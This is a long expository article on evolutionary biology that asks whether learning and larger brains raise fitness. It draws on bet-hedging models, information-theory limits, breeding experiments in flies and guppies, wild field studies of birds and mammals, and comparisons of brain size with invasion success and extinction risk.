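Desert annual plants are a well-known example. A seed that germinates in a drought year dies without reproducing, so some seeds wait in the ground for a year or more. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* credits Cohen with proposing bet-hedging to explain such seeds. Similarly, a few *E. coli* cells switch at random into a slow-growing form that can survive antibiotics. Unlike the resistant mutants described earlier, these cells are genetically identical to their neighbours, and their descendants can switch back. *Information and fitness in two-state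 systems* lists this "persistence" as experimental evidence of bet-hedging, along with variation in whether bacteria build flagella, the filaments they swim with.

Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010), in *The fitness value of information*, note that when seeds or tadpoles develop at different speeds, biologists often cannot tell whether the variation is random bet-hedging or whether each individual is responding to a cue. Some species seem to do both. For instance, a plant could improve on blind bet-hedging if its seeds germinated more readily after signs of a wet year.

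Bet-hedging helps only because all the insects face the same state. *The fitness value of information* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2018; first circulated in 2005) distinguishes this shared risk from individual risk. Drought affects a whole herd, while a predator usually takes one animal at a time. If each insect in the model had its own independent chance of meeting state A, good and bad luck would even out across the population every year. At p = 0.7, the fixed type would multiply by the full 1.55 each year, mixing types would only slow growth, and learning would be favored only if its cost were below 22.5%.

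### The most that information can be worth

Bergstrom and Lachmann define the fitness value of information as the greatest cost that natural selection would favour paying for it. They measure it as a difference between logarithms of growth rates. In the model at p = 0.7, it is

ln(2) − ln(1.36) = 0.39.

The limit on this value comes from information theory, which measures uncertainty by entropy. For two states, entropy is

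H = −[p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

At p = 0.7 this gives 0.61 natural units, or 0.88 bits. The mutual information between a cue and the environment is how much the cue reduces this uncertainty. A perfect cue removes all of it, so its mutual information is also 0.61. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues prove that a cue that all individuals share cannot raise long-run growth by more than its mutual information. The learner's 0.39 is within that limit.

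Bergstrom and Lachmann explain the connection with ten equally likely environments, each of which kills every organism that does not match it. Without a cue, an organism can do no better than pick one of ten forms at random, and a tenth of the population survives. If a cue narrows the possibilities to five, a fifth survives. Halving the possibilities provides one bit of information and doubles the number of survivors.

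The insects gain less than the maximum because a mismatch does not kill them. If it did, the best mixture at p = 0.7 would be 70% type A and would grow by a factor of 1.09 a year, while a perfectly informed population would still grow by a factor of 2. The difference between the logarithms would then equal the maximum, 0.61. Information is worth less to organisms that can survive a mismatch, which may be one reason why a tough animal such as an oyster manages with so little of it.

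The limit applies whatever the payoffs are, so it also caps how much output is worth giving up to learn. At p = 0.7, perfect knowledge of the state is never worth more than 46% of output. With two equally likely states, the cap is 50%, and with ten it is 90%. An environment with more possible states can therefore justify giving up more output to support a brain, as Godfrey-Smith's thesis suggests. But it need not, because different states may not call for different behaviour. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that the time of sunrise on Mars is as much information as the time of sunrise on Earth, but few if any species on Earth have a use for it.

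*Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* reports an earlier result that free information never lowers an organism's expected reproductive success, since the organism can always ignore it. But if gathering the information itself lowers reproductive success, an organism may do better without it.

The proof also assumes a shared cue, whereas animals usually learn from their own experience. Suppose the insects' information is right only 80% of the time. If they all rely on the same forecast, the whole population can be wrong at once, and the forecast is worth at most 0.14, slightly less than its mutual information of 0.16. If each insect investigates for itself and their mistakes are independent, 80% of them match the state every year. The population then grows by a factor of 1.7 every year, and the information is worth 0.23, which is more than the mutual information between one insect's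 cue and the environment. *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells* (Kobayashi and Sughiyama, 2019) shows that individually sensed signals have this advantage on average, because selection favours the individuals that happened to receive better signals. Imperfect learners still cannot do better than perfectly informed ones, so learning can be worth at most 0.39 in the model at p = 0.7.

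### Evolving learning in fruit flies

Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested this kind of theory on fruit flies. The flies first tasted two foods, one of which contained bitter quinine, and then chose where to lay their eggs. The researchers decided which eggs would produce the next generation. This let them separately control how often the same food was the right choice from one generation to the next (the fixity of the best action) and how often it was right to avoid the food that had tasted bitter (the reliability of experience).

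If the ability to learn does not itself reduce survival or reproduction, it should evolve when experience identifies the best choice more often than any fixed choice is best. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fly's experience identifies the best food 90% of the time. Flies should learn if the same food is best in 60% of generations, but they should ignore their experience if the same food is best in 95%.

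The results supported the theory. The doctoral thesis *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) reports that, after 30 generations, whether a population had evolved to learn depended on the combination of reliability and fixity. Reliable experience was not enough to favour learning if a fixed preference worked just as well.

A second experiment in the thesis ran for 40 generations and varied the reliability of smells and colours. The flies evolved to learn better about smells than about colours when smells were the reliable guide, and the reverse when colours were reliable. Selection had improved a particular kind of learning, but there was no sign that it had improved learning in general.

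These experiments are better evidence about causes than a comparison of wild species would be, because the researchers set the conditions, whereas anyone comparing living species has to guess what their ancestors' environments were like. But the experiments don't show how often the right conditions occur in nature, and they concern a very simple kind of learning. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) describes the literature of direct tests as still small, and adds that "change" has quite different meanings in different models.

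### What the model leaves out

The insects in the model have only one problem to solve. In *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, Dridi and Lehmann (2016) show that learning can benefit an animal even if nothing changes between generations, as long as the animal meets more kinds of challenge than it can store responses for. In their model, an animal has a limited memory, which it can fill with inborn responses or leave free for learned ones. It forgets learned responses that it hasn't used for too long.

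Suppose an animal could meet 1,000 challenges and has room for ten responses. If all ten are inborn, it has a response ready for 1% of the challenges it meets. If it learns instead, and spends long periods among the same five challenges, it will remember the one it faces about 89% of the time. But if it meets 500 challenges in random order, that figure falls to 2%. Variety over a lifetime favours learning only when challenges repeat often enough from day to day, so learning pays only with both Godfrey-Smith's complexity and the regularity that Turner and colleagues discuss. The insect model also leaves out the possibility that one ability could solve many different problems, which would spread the cost c over all of them.

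The insects' behaviour also has no effect on which state comes next. This is unrealistic for social animals, whose decisions about whom to approach, help or avoid create much of the environment they then face. Hahn and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop between minds and societies.

The model also limits what learning can achieve, because organisms in it cannot change their environment. Even the best learners can at most double each year, which the fixed type does without learning when every year is in state A. Learning can only recover growth that would otherwise be lost to uncertainty. An animal that stored food or built a shelter could make bad years less harmful and pass those conditions on to offspring that had learned nothing. The model cannot represent these effects by changing p or c.

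## Whether smarter animals leave more offspring

In The New York Times (2008), the evolutionary biologist Tadeusz Kawecki asked why "most animals remained dumb" if it is so great to be smart. The insect model suggests that, for most animals, the drawbacks of better learning may outweigh its benefits. But the model used an invented figure for those drawbacks, so it can't show whether they are that large in real animals.

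Biologists look for the benefits and drawbacks of intelligence in two ways. Some breed animals for faster learning or larger brains and see what else changes. These experiments can show cause and effect, though in artificial surroundings. Others test individual animals, usually wild ones, and record which survive and breed. These studies are closer to natural selection, but they can mislead, because a healthy animal may both learn quickly and live long without one causing the other.

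### Fruit flies bred to learn

In *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, Kawecki describes how he and Frederic Mery bred flies to remember which of two fruits had tasted bitter. In each generation, the researchers gave the flies orange and pineapple, one of them laced with bitter quinine. Three hours later they offered both fruits without quinine, and bred only from the eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. They switched which fruit was bitter between generations, so an inborn preference for one fruit was no help. The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test, but within two dozen generations their descendants learned well.

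In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that larvae of the improved flies competed less well for scarce food than larvae of ordinary flies. They put eggs from each group into separate vials with eggs from a white-eyed strain and so little food that fewer than half of the larvae survived. The ordinary flies made up about 80% of the survivors in their vials, while the improved flies made up only about 55% in theirs. Crosses between the fly populations ruled out inbreeding as the cause.

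That is a loss of about 70%, far above the 37.5% at which learning stopped being an advantage in the insect model, even under the most favourable odds. But the vials were a harsh test. When food was plentiful, the improved flies developed as fast as ordinary ones, grew as large and were as fertile when young.

Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that the same flies also aged faster and lived 15% shorter lives on average. The team then tested flies bred for long life and found that, when young, they learned almost 40% less well than their own controls. Finding the trade-off in both directions makes it unlikely to be an accident of one breeding experiment. But Kawecki doubts that the shorter lifespan matters much in nature, where flies rarely grow old. He thinks the weakness of the larvae matters more.

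Better learning doesn't always come with such large drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) found that parasitic wasps bred for fast learning lived as long as ordinary wasps and laid as many eggs. The only sign of a drawback was that learning ability gradually declined once the researchers stopped selecting for it.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

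In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues reported a similar experiment on guppies. They let pairs breed, dissected the parents to weigh their brains, and kept the young of the pairs with the largest or smallest brains for their body size. After two generations the brains of the two groups differed by 9%. Large-brained females did better at a task in which the number of symbols on a card showed where to find food. But large-brained fish had smaller guts (by 20% in males and 8% in females) and produced 19% fewer young in their first brood. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe, who study animal cognition, have questioned whether success at the symbol task is good evidence of greater intelligence.

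Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues later tested whether larger brains help guppies avoid predators. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), they put 4,800 guppies, evenly divided by sex and brain size, into six artificial streams. They added one pike cichlid, which eats guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors for 13 weeks. In a third study, *Large brains, short life* (2019), Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm kept 60 guppies in separate tanks, with ample food and no predators, until they died.

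| Measure | Large-brained guppies | Small-brained guppies |
|---|---|---|
| Females alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males alive after 13 weeks with a predator | 38.3% | 40.0% |
| Average lifespan in a safe tank | 1,044 days | 1,274 days |

The difference in survival between the males was too small to distinguish from chance. Large-brained males are more colourful, which attracts females but probably also predators, so the colour may have cancelled out any survival advantage from the brain. The researchers recorded only survival, so they could not tell whether these males would have offset the risk from predators by fathering more young.

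We can combine the results for females in a rough calculation. Suppose that a female has to survive 13 weeks with a predator and then has one brood. Large-brained females are 15% more likely to survive but have 19% fewer young, so they leave

1.15 × 0.81 ≈ 0.93

times as many young as small-brained females. If they have to survive for 26 weeks at the same death rates, the figure rises to 1.15² × 0.81 ≈ 1.07, and the larger brain pays. Without any predators it is 0.81. Real guppies breed repeatedly and the experiments took place under different conditions, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they show how the same brain could raise fitness in one stream and lower it in the next.

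The difference in lifespan probably matters less. If predators halve a population every 13 weeks, only about one guppy in 2,000 lives for 1,000 days.

It is also uncertain whether large-brained females survived because they were cleverer. Guppies from the same large-brained lines are more exploratory and have a weaker hormonal response to stress, either of which might affect how they behave near a predator. *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* describes a later predation experiment in which the large females that survived had relatively large brains, but the small females that survived had relatively small ones.

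### The expensive brain hypothesis

Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik's expensive brain hypothesis, proposed in 2009, is that a larger brain can evolve only if the animal takes in more energy or spends less on something else, such as digestion, growth or reproduction. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler had suggested a narrower version, in which smaller guts freed energy for our ancestors' larger brains. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, and in infants it can use up to half.

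The guppies fit the hypothesis well. Besides having smaller guts and fewer offspring, large-brained guppies grow more slowly when young and have weaker innate immunity, the body's first line of defence against infection. The flies fit it too, because their larvae suffered when food was short.

But neither experiment shows that energy was the cause. When food is plentiful, large-brained guppies eat no more than small-brained ones and digest their food equally well. As of 2019, the researchers had not measured whether large-brained guppies use energy faster. Some genes may simply affect both the brain and the gut. A larger brain also doesn't always use more energy, as shown by the harvester ants with heavy but energy-efficient brains.

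The hypothesis is also hard to refute by counting offspring. An animal can fuel a larger brain by finding more food, perhaps with the brain's help, so its growth and reproduction need not suffer. The wasps that learned quickly with almost no disadvantage are therefore compatible with the hypothesis. A proper test would measure how much energy an animal takes in and how its body uses that energy.

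### Animals that reduce their brains

If nervous tissue uses a lot of energy, we should expect some animals to get rid of it when they no longer need it. Common shrews, whose brains shrink for the winter, are one example. In 2017 Javier Lázaro and colleagues published X-rays of wild shrews that they had caught repeatedly. The braincases shrank by about 15% between summer and winter and grew back by about 9% in spring. Cecilia Baldoni and colleagues reported in 2025 that the brain shrinks by losing water rather than cells. Other organs shrink too, and nobody knows how much of the energy saved in winter comes from the brain.

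Some parasites have lost far more. The larva of the barnacle *Sacculina* swims freely and has limbs and a simple eye. A female larva injects a small clump of cells into a crab, where they grow through the body like roots and absorb food. The adult has no limbs or gut, and only a single small cluster of nerve cells. Myxozoans, microscopic parasites of fish and worms, have no nervous system at all, although genetic evidence shows that they descend from relatives of jellyfish. Their ancestors probably had a simple net of nerves but no brain. Biologists have described more than 2,000 species of myxozoans, so by that measure of success, losing the nervous system has not hurt the group.

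These parasites lost guts and limbs as well as nerves, because a host finds and digests much of their food for them. They show that selection doesn't always favour keeping a nervous system, but not that they lost nerves because thinking used too much energy. An animal that never moves has little use for the nerves that control movement, whether or not its ancestors were intelligent.

Koalas are a weaker example. Their brains are small even compared with those of wombats, their closest living relatives, but comparing living species can't show whether koala brains shrank or wombat brains grew. Determining which happened would require fossil skulls from their ancestors.

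Sea squirts, the most famous example, replace a nervous system suited to swimming with one suited to staying still. A popular story misleadingly says that a young sea squirt finds a rock to live on, then eats its own brain because it no longer needs one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett repeated the story in 1991 and compared it to a professor getting tenure. The larva does settle permanently, and its body breaks down and reabsorbs the tail and most of the larval nervous system. But the animal then builds a new cluster of nerve cells, partly from larval cells that survive, and uses it to control the openings through which it pumps water.

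### Slow learners that did better in the wild

In *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees*, Evans, Smith and Raine (2017) measured how quickly 85 bumblebees from five colonies learned to associate the colour yellow with food. They fitted the bees with radio tags and let them forage outdoors in Surrey, England. Forty-nine bees foraged regularly, making 4,619 trips. Fast and slow learners collected nectar and pollen at similar rates and made a similar number of trips each day, but fast learners foraged for fewer days, so slow learners seem to have brought back more food in total.

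The researchers suggest that fast learners may have died sooner because their nervous systems used more energy, but they did not measure this. They also weighed or scored the food from only about 9% of trips, so the conclusion about total food depends mainly on how many days the bees foraged. Worker bees seldom have offspring of their own, so fitness depends on whether the food they collect helps the colony produce new queens and males.

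An earlier study by Nigel Raine and Lars Chittka found the opposite. Colonies of slower learners brought back 40% less nectar. Evans and colleagues used a better method, because they followed the same bees they had tested, while Raine and Chittka tested some workers in each colony and observed others. But the earlier study also took place in a city, where quick learning may be more useful if good flowers are harder to find.

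Madden, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *The quick are the dead*, found that pheasants that were slower to learn a reversed rule were more likely to survive in the wild. They raised chicks in captivity and taught them to find hidden mealworms, by position in one year and by the surrounding colour in the next. They then reversed the rule, so that birds that had learned to choose blue, for example, had to choose green. They released the birds into the wild at ten weeks old, on a farm in Devon, England. Of the 154 birds in the analysis, 76 were alive after 60 days, and these survivors had been about 30% slower than the others to learn the reversed rule.

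Among heavy birds, those that learned the first rule quickly were more likely to survive than those that learned it slowly, while the reverse was true among light birds. The researchers suggest that heavy birds may be dominant and so better able to use the food they discover.

Madden's team thinks that flexibility may have been a handicap on this farm because the food supply was so predictable. The farm had 36 feeders full of wheat, and a pheasant that kept returning to the same one would meet fewer foxes than one that went looking for something better. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Birds that were quick to reverse did not visit more feeders, and birds that explored more as chicks were no more likely to die. A lack of energy does not seem to explain the deaths either, since quick learners weighed as much as slow ones and none of the carcasses showed signs of starvation.

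The result also needs to be replicated. The effect was similar in size in both years, but when each year was analysed separately, it was statistically significant only in the first. The researchers measured learning by how much a bird improved between its first 15 and last 15 choices, which could give low scores to birds that did well from the start.

Poor memory can even help an animal reproduce. Male prairie voles with brain and genetic features linked to poor spatial memory get lost, wander about and meet more females, so they have more offspring. A different strategy may be best if females are few and a male has to guard the one he has found.

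### Where better memory or problem-solving pays

The clearest benefits are seen in birds that store food. Mountain chickadees, small birds of western North America, hide tens of thousands of food items and need to find them again in winter, according to *What's in a mate?*. To measure their spatial memory in the wild, Vladimir Pravosudov's group put up sets of eight feeders that recognise a tag on a bird's leg. Only one feeder in each set opens for a given bird, and the researchers count how many wrong feeders it tries before the right one.

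In 2019 Benjamin Sonnenberg and colleagues from this group reported that young chickadees that made fewer errors were more likely to survive their first winter. In 2024 Joseph Welklin and colleagues, who had followed 227 chickadees for their whole lives, reported that those with better spatial memory lived longer. Better memory may also help males leave more young, since females lay more eggs in good breeding conditions if their mate has a better memory.

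These studies are convincing because they tested an ability the birds obviously need. Chickadees living higher in the mountains, where winters are harsher, also have better spatial memory than those lower down, as we would expect if the value of memory depends on conditions. We still can't rule out that healthier birds both remembered more and lived longer. *Individual variation in spatial reference memory influences cache site choice*, a 2025 study of another food-storing bird, reports that birds with more accurate memories carried food further before hiding it, so memory might help by protecting food from thieves.

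A link between an ability and survival or reproduction leads to evolution only if offspring inherit the ability. Vámos, McCallum and Shaw (2025) point out in *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird* that few researchers have checked whether wild animals do, with mixed results. The breeding experiments on flies and guppies do show that learning ability and brain size can be inherited.

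Researchers have found benefits in other animals, using wider sets of tests:

- **Australian magpies.** In 2018 Benjamin Ashton and colleagues gave 56 wild magpies four tests of learning, memory and self-control. Birds that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and females with high overall scores raised more young. Birds from larger groups also scored higher, which suggests that social life affects how well a magpie performs.
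- **African striped mice.** Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, tested 143 wild mice. Those that were better at solving problems and at holding back an unhelpful response survived longer. Surviving males were also better at learning a reversed rule, which is the skill that seemed to harm pheasants.
- **Grey mouse lemurs.** Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, tested 198 of these small primates. Lemurs that did better on the cognitive tests lived longer, but so did heavier lemurs and more exploratory ones. More exploratory lemurs tended to do worse on the tests, so there seem to be at least two ways for a mouse lemur to live a long life, and only one of them involves doing well on cognitive tests.

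### What the studies show together

In the 2025 review by Madden and colleagues, better cognitive performance was linked to significantly higher fitness in 48 of the 211 comparisons and significantly lower fitness in 14. The other 149 found no significant link. If performance never affected fitness, and researchers used the usual 5% threshold for significance, chance would produce about five significant results in each direction. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the 48 positive results, unless researchers left a very large number of other results unpublished.

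Some selective reporting has probably occurred. Larger studies were less likely to find a significant link, which is a common sign that small studies get published only when they find something. None of the 45 studies had registered its plans in advance. About 70% of the significant links were restricted, for example to one sex or to certain conditions. Some of these restrictions may be real, as with the heavy and light pheasants, but researchers who look at enough subgroups will eventually find a link in one by chance.

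No study in the review measured how many offspring animals had over their lifetimes. The best measure of reproduction was the number of young that reached independence in a single year, although many of the species breed for several years. After allowing for other differences between studies, the reviewers estimated that a test had a 43% chance of showing a significant link between intelligence and survival, but only a 9% chance of showing one between intelligence and reproduction.

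Survival is a poor substitute for lifetime reproduction. In one experiment, male worms bred for better learning about smells survived less well but fathered more offspring. Large-brained female guppies had fewer young, though they survived better among predators. Judging by survival alone, we would be wrong about the worms and perhaps about the guppies.

The evidence suggests that being smarter can increase or reduce an animal's number of offspring, depending on the ability and the conditions, with more cases of benefit than of harm. We would expect this of an ordinary adaptation. The evidence is weaker on how often each condition occurs, because researchers choose which animals to study and tend not to test those, such as oysters, that seem unlikely to have the ability. Twenty-eight of the 45 studies were of birds.

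### Whether these tests measure general cognition

Most of these studies test one specialised ability, such as a chickadee's memory for hidden food. In Madden's review, about 70% of the 211 comparisons were of specific abilities, and only 17 used an overall score meant to capture general intelligence.

Overall scores have given mixed results. They predicted the number of offspring that female magpies raised, but they did not predict survival in striped mice, even though some of the separate abilities did. In spotted bowerbirds, neither an overall score nor any of the six tests behind it predicted which males mated most. According to the review's summary, general abilities were more likely than specific ones to be linked with fitness, but its detailed results clearly support this only for broad skills such as problem-solving, which fall between the two. There were too few comparisons for the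 reviewers to tell whether overall scores predicted fitness better or worse than the other measures.

The breeding experiments also conflict on whether selection can improve learning in general. Kawecki's flies, bred to avoid a bitter fruit, were also better at avoiding a smell that came with violent shaking. The new task involved a different behaviour and kind of punishment, so the improvement extended beyond the original task, but both tasks involved learning that a smell meant something unpleasant. In Dunlap-Lehtilä's experiment, by contrast, flies improved at learning about smells or about colours, depending on which had been reliable. Larger brains don't help with everything either. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that when 96 female guppies had to keep relearning which choice brought food, their brain size did not predict how they went about it.

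General cognition should be most useful in unfamiliar conditions, and these studies are badly suited to detecting that benefit. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition*, a 2025 review, notes that most of them last only two or three years and could miss the effects of rare but severe events. Suppose that a talent for solving new problems helps only in a drought that comes, on average, one year in 20. A three-year study then has an 86% chance of including no drought, in which case researchers would see the talent's disadvantages but not its benefit.

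## Whether large-brained species spread further and last longer

Comparing species can reveal benefits that a short field study would miss, because the record of which species spread, declined or died out includes severe droughts, ice ages and the arrival of people. Researchers have used this record to test the cognitive buffer hypothesis, the idea that a large brain protects an animal from unfamiliar or changing conditions by letting it change its behaviour. A bird might switch to a new food when its usual one runs out. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* (Fristoe and Botero, 2019) gives a version in which variable and unpredictable surroundings should favour large brains despite the energy they use. If the hypothesis is right, large-brained species should settle more easily in new places and be less likely to die out.

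### Correcting for body size and ancestry

"Large-brained" in these studies means large-brained for the animal's body size. Correcting for body size matters in studies of extinction because large animals tend to breed slowly and attract hunters, regardless of brain size. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, used data from 2,062 species to calculate the expected brain size for a given body size. In their data, a bird that weighs twice as much as another typically has a brain about 50% heavier. If its brain is twice as heavy, it counts as the larger-brained of the two.

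Shared ancestry can also make the evidence misleading. There are about 400 species of parrot, most of them large-brained, and they inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor. If parrots survive well, the reason could be their strong beaks or long lives rather than their brains, and their survival is closer to one piece of evidence than to 400. Researchers therefore use family trees to account for the similarity of close relatives.

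### Settling in new places

In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 cases in which people had released birds outside their native regions, and found that large-brained species were more likely to establish themselves. They also found evidence that the advantage came from a readiness to try new behaviour. The study is fairly strong evidence because the birds did not choose where to go. But people chose which species to release and how many birds, and larger releases are more likely to succeed.

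*Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) found the same pattern in amphibians and reptiles introduced to six of the seven biogeographic regions. In the seventh, Australasia, species with smaller brains did better. The researchers suggest that food may be too scarce there for a large brain to be worth the energy.

It is less clear that brain size is a good measure of readiness to innovate. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, a 2021 study, found that innovative species were better invaders, but it found no correlation between brain size and innovation in the 144 species with brain data. By contrast, *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* linked larger brains to both problem-solving and innovation in passerines. However, brain size did not predict how well a species learned associations, relearned a reversed rule or controlled itself.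 Large brains may therefore help with some problems without making an animal more flexible in general.

Large-brained species do not always spread further when they move without human help. *Commonness and ecology, but not bigger brains, predict urban living in birds* (Dale, Lifjeld and Rowe, 2015) compared 93 sites in Oslo with 188 in the surrounding forest and farmland. The birds most widespread in the city were common nearby and found suitable places to breed. A common species has more chances to colonise a city, just as releasing more animals gives an introduction more chances to succeed. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of animal behaviour on islands, lists a study of 40 species of crow and raven in which brain size did not predict which ones colonised islands. Carnivores with larger brains even tend to have smaller geographic ranges, according to *Increased brain size of the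 dwarf Channel Island fox*.

### Living with variable weather

Fristoe and colleagues tested whether large brains keep populations steady. They used volunteers' counts of birds along fixed roadside routes every breeding season to estimate how much the populations of 126 North American land bird species fluctuated from year to year. Large-brained species had fairly steady populations everywhere, while populations of small-brained species fluctuated more where temperature or rainfall varied more.

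Other traits could explain some of this pattern, so the team allowed for lifespan, migration, body size and several more. All the traits together explained only 22% of the variation. Only 27 species had the data needed to also allow for the effect of crowding on population growth, and among them the result for brain size was on the border of statistical significance.

If variable weather made large brains evolve, lineages should have moved into variable habitats first and evolved larger brains afterwards. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) found larger brains in more variable environments among over 1,200 species, but could not establish which came first. Fristoe's team used a family tree of 1,288 non-migratory species to estimate how often lineages had switched between small and large brains, and between stable and variable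 habitats. Large-brained lineages were more likely than small-brained ones to move into variable habitats, but large brains were generally no more likely to evolve in variable habitats than in stable ones. Parrots and hornbills, for example, seem to have evolved theirs in stable climates.

This supports the idea that large brains help birds cope with variable conditions, but not that they evolved for that reason. Fristoe and colleagues acknowledge that birds in a stable climate can still face other kinds of variation. Parrots and hornbills, for instance, have to find trees that fruit at different times and places.

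Birds can also cope with harsh conditions without a large brain. Migratory birds had steady numbers in every kind of environment, probably because they leave before the worst weather. Grouse have small brains but stay all year in places with harsh winters. In WashU's *Big brains or big guts* (2019), Fristoe explains that small-brained birds like these eat fibrous plants, which are available even in winter but need a large gut to digest. They also have many young each year, so their numbers can recover after a bad winter. Large-brained birds recover less easily because they tend to raise fewer young and spend longer on each.

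### Innovation and extinction in birds

Ducatez, Sol and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioural plasticity is associated with reduced extinction risk in birds*, studied innovation directly instead of using brain size. They searched 204 ornithology journals for reports of birds eating new foods or using new feeding techniques. They then compared these reports with the extinction-risk categories of 8,645 species on the International Union for Conservation of Nature's (IUCN) Red List. Innovative species were less likely to be at risk, and the more innovations recorded for a species, the more likely its population was to be stable or growing. The result held after the team allowed for body size, breadth of diet and habitat, migration and living on islands.

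The main worry is that common species could look more innovative than they are because people see them more often. A common garden bird has far more chances to be seen doing something new than a rare bird on a remote island. Studies of this kind have to correct for how much attention each species gets, but they can't do so perfectly.

Innovative species were less at risk from habitat changes but no safer from invasive species or hunting, according to McGill Reporter's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction*. In McGill's statement on the study, Sol says that the most innovative species have longer generations, which makes them more vulnerable to hunting.

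### How slow reproduction endangers large-brained mammals

In living mammals, larger brains go with a higher risk of extinction. Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, analysed 474 species and argued that the danger comes from slow reproduction:

1. A mammal with a larger brain for its size has longer pregnancies and weans its young later, probably because growing a brain takes so much energy. It also tends to have smaller litters.
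2. Each female therefore raises fewer young in a given time, which lowers the fastest rate at which the population can grow.
3. When people start killing more of the animals, births cannot make up for the extra deaths.
4. The population shrinks, and the species moves into a higher category of risk on the Red List.

The researchers had data on pregnancy, weaning and Red List category, but nobody has measured how fast the population can grow for most species, so the middle steps are an interpretation, though a natural one. It fits the results for the 228 species in the sample that people hunt or otherwise exploit, in which longer pregnancies and later weaning went with higher extinction risk. Neither was linked to higher risk in the 40 species whose only threat was habitat loss, but just 11 of those were classed as threatened, so the test was weak.

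Once the team allowed for these traits and for population density, brain size had no detectable effect on risk. The estimate was very imprecise, so a modest benefit or harm is still possible. Among primates, however, larger brains went with higher risk even after these corrections, so something besides slow breeding may also endanger large-brained primates.

An animal's weight varies with its condition, so brain size might simply be a better measure of its overall size. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their result, because the best-fitting models included both brain size and body weight.

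An invented example shows how little hunting a slow breeder can withstand. Suppose a fast-breeding species would grow by 30% a year without hunting and a slow-breeding one by 5%, and hunters kill 10% of each every year. The fast breeder still grows by 17% a year (1.3 × 0.9 = 1.17). The slow breeder shrinks by 5.5% a year (1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945), so a population of 1,000 falls to about 320 in 20 years. If the slow breeders are clever enough to avoid half of these deaths, their population still falls to about 950 over the same period. To survive, they would have to keep losses to hunting below 4.8% a year, while the fast breeder could withstand 23%.

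Intelligence can help individuals avoid hunters without saving the species. Anders Møller and Johannes Erritzøe reported in 2016 that birds shot by hunters tended to have smaller brains than birds that died in other ways.

Birds may partly escape the disadvantage of slow reproduction. Gonzalez-Voyer's team notes that in species with helpless chicks, larger brains do not reduce the number of young, because the mother has help feeding the chicks. This might explain why studies of birds and mammals give different results.

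### Primates and the other great apes

Earlier comparisons had shown that large-brained primates start breeding later and give birth less often, and that living longer seems too small a benefit to make up for this. In *Slowly but Surely*, a study of 18 wild primate species, Song and van Schaik (2025) found that more of the young of large-brained species survive to breed, which could explain why selection favoured such slow breeding. The effect was already visible in the first year of life, and they think it is because large-brained parents feed and protect their young more effectively.

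Slow living is the main confounder, because a mother who has few young and takes few risks is more likely to survive to look after them, whatever the size of her brain. The sample is also small and includes only unhunted populations in largely undisturbed habitats. When a hunter shoots a mother, her infant often dies too, so a strategy that works well in an undisturbed forest can fail badly when hunters arrive. In the largest-brained primates, the maximum population growth rate is close to zero even without hunting.

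The great apes other than humans are in this position:

| Species | Range | Red List category |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Scattered forests and woodland from Senegal to Tanzania | Endangered |
| Bonobo | Forests south of the Congo River | Endangered |
| Western gorilla | West-central Africa | Critically endangered |
| Eastern gorilla | Eastern Congo, Uganda and Rwanda | Critically endangered |
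| Bornean orangutan | Borneo | Critically endangered |
| Sumatran orangutan | Northern Sumatra | Critically endangered |
| Tapanuli orangutan | One area of forest in Sumatra, with fewer than 800 animals | Critically endangered |

Orangutans once lived as far north as southern China. A female typically gives birth once every seven or eight years, so she has a daughter about once every 15 years. By contrast, the rhesus macaque, a smaller-brained monkey that can breed every year or two, lives from Afghanistan to China, often in towns, and is not threatened.

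This is suggestive, but great apes are also large and mostly depend on forests. Because they are closely related, their seven cases provide much less evidence than seven independent ones would.

### Why studies of past extinctions give the opposite result

Over longer periods, large-brained mammals seem to have survived better. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago. Most researchers think humans played at least some part in these extinctions. The living species had brains 83% larger than extinct species of similar size. The gap fell to 53% when the study allowed for differences between the main orders of mammals, and to 14% when it used a full family tree.

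Much of the original difference was therefore between whole groups. Giant ground sloths and the armoured glyptodonts had small brains, but they also lived in South America, where the animals had no experience of human hunters. Body size still mattered most in which species died out, but brain size improved the predictions and might help explain why elephants survived and the smaller-brained American mastodon did not.

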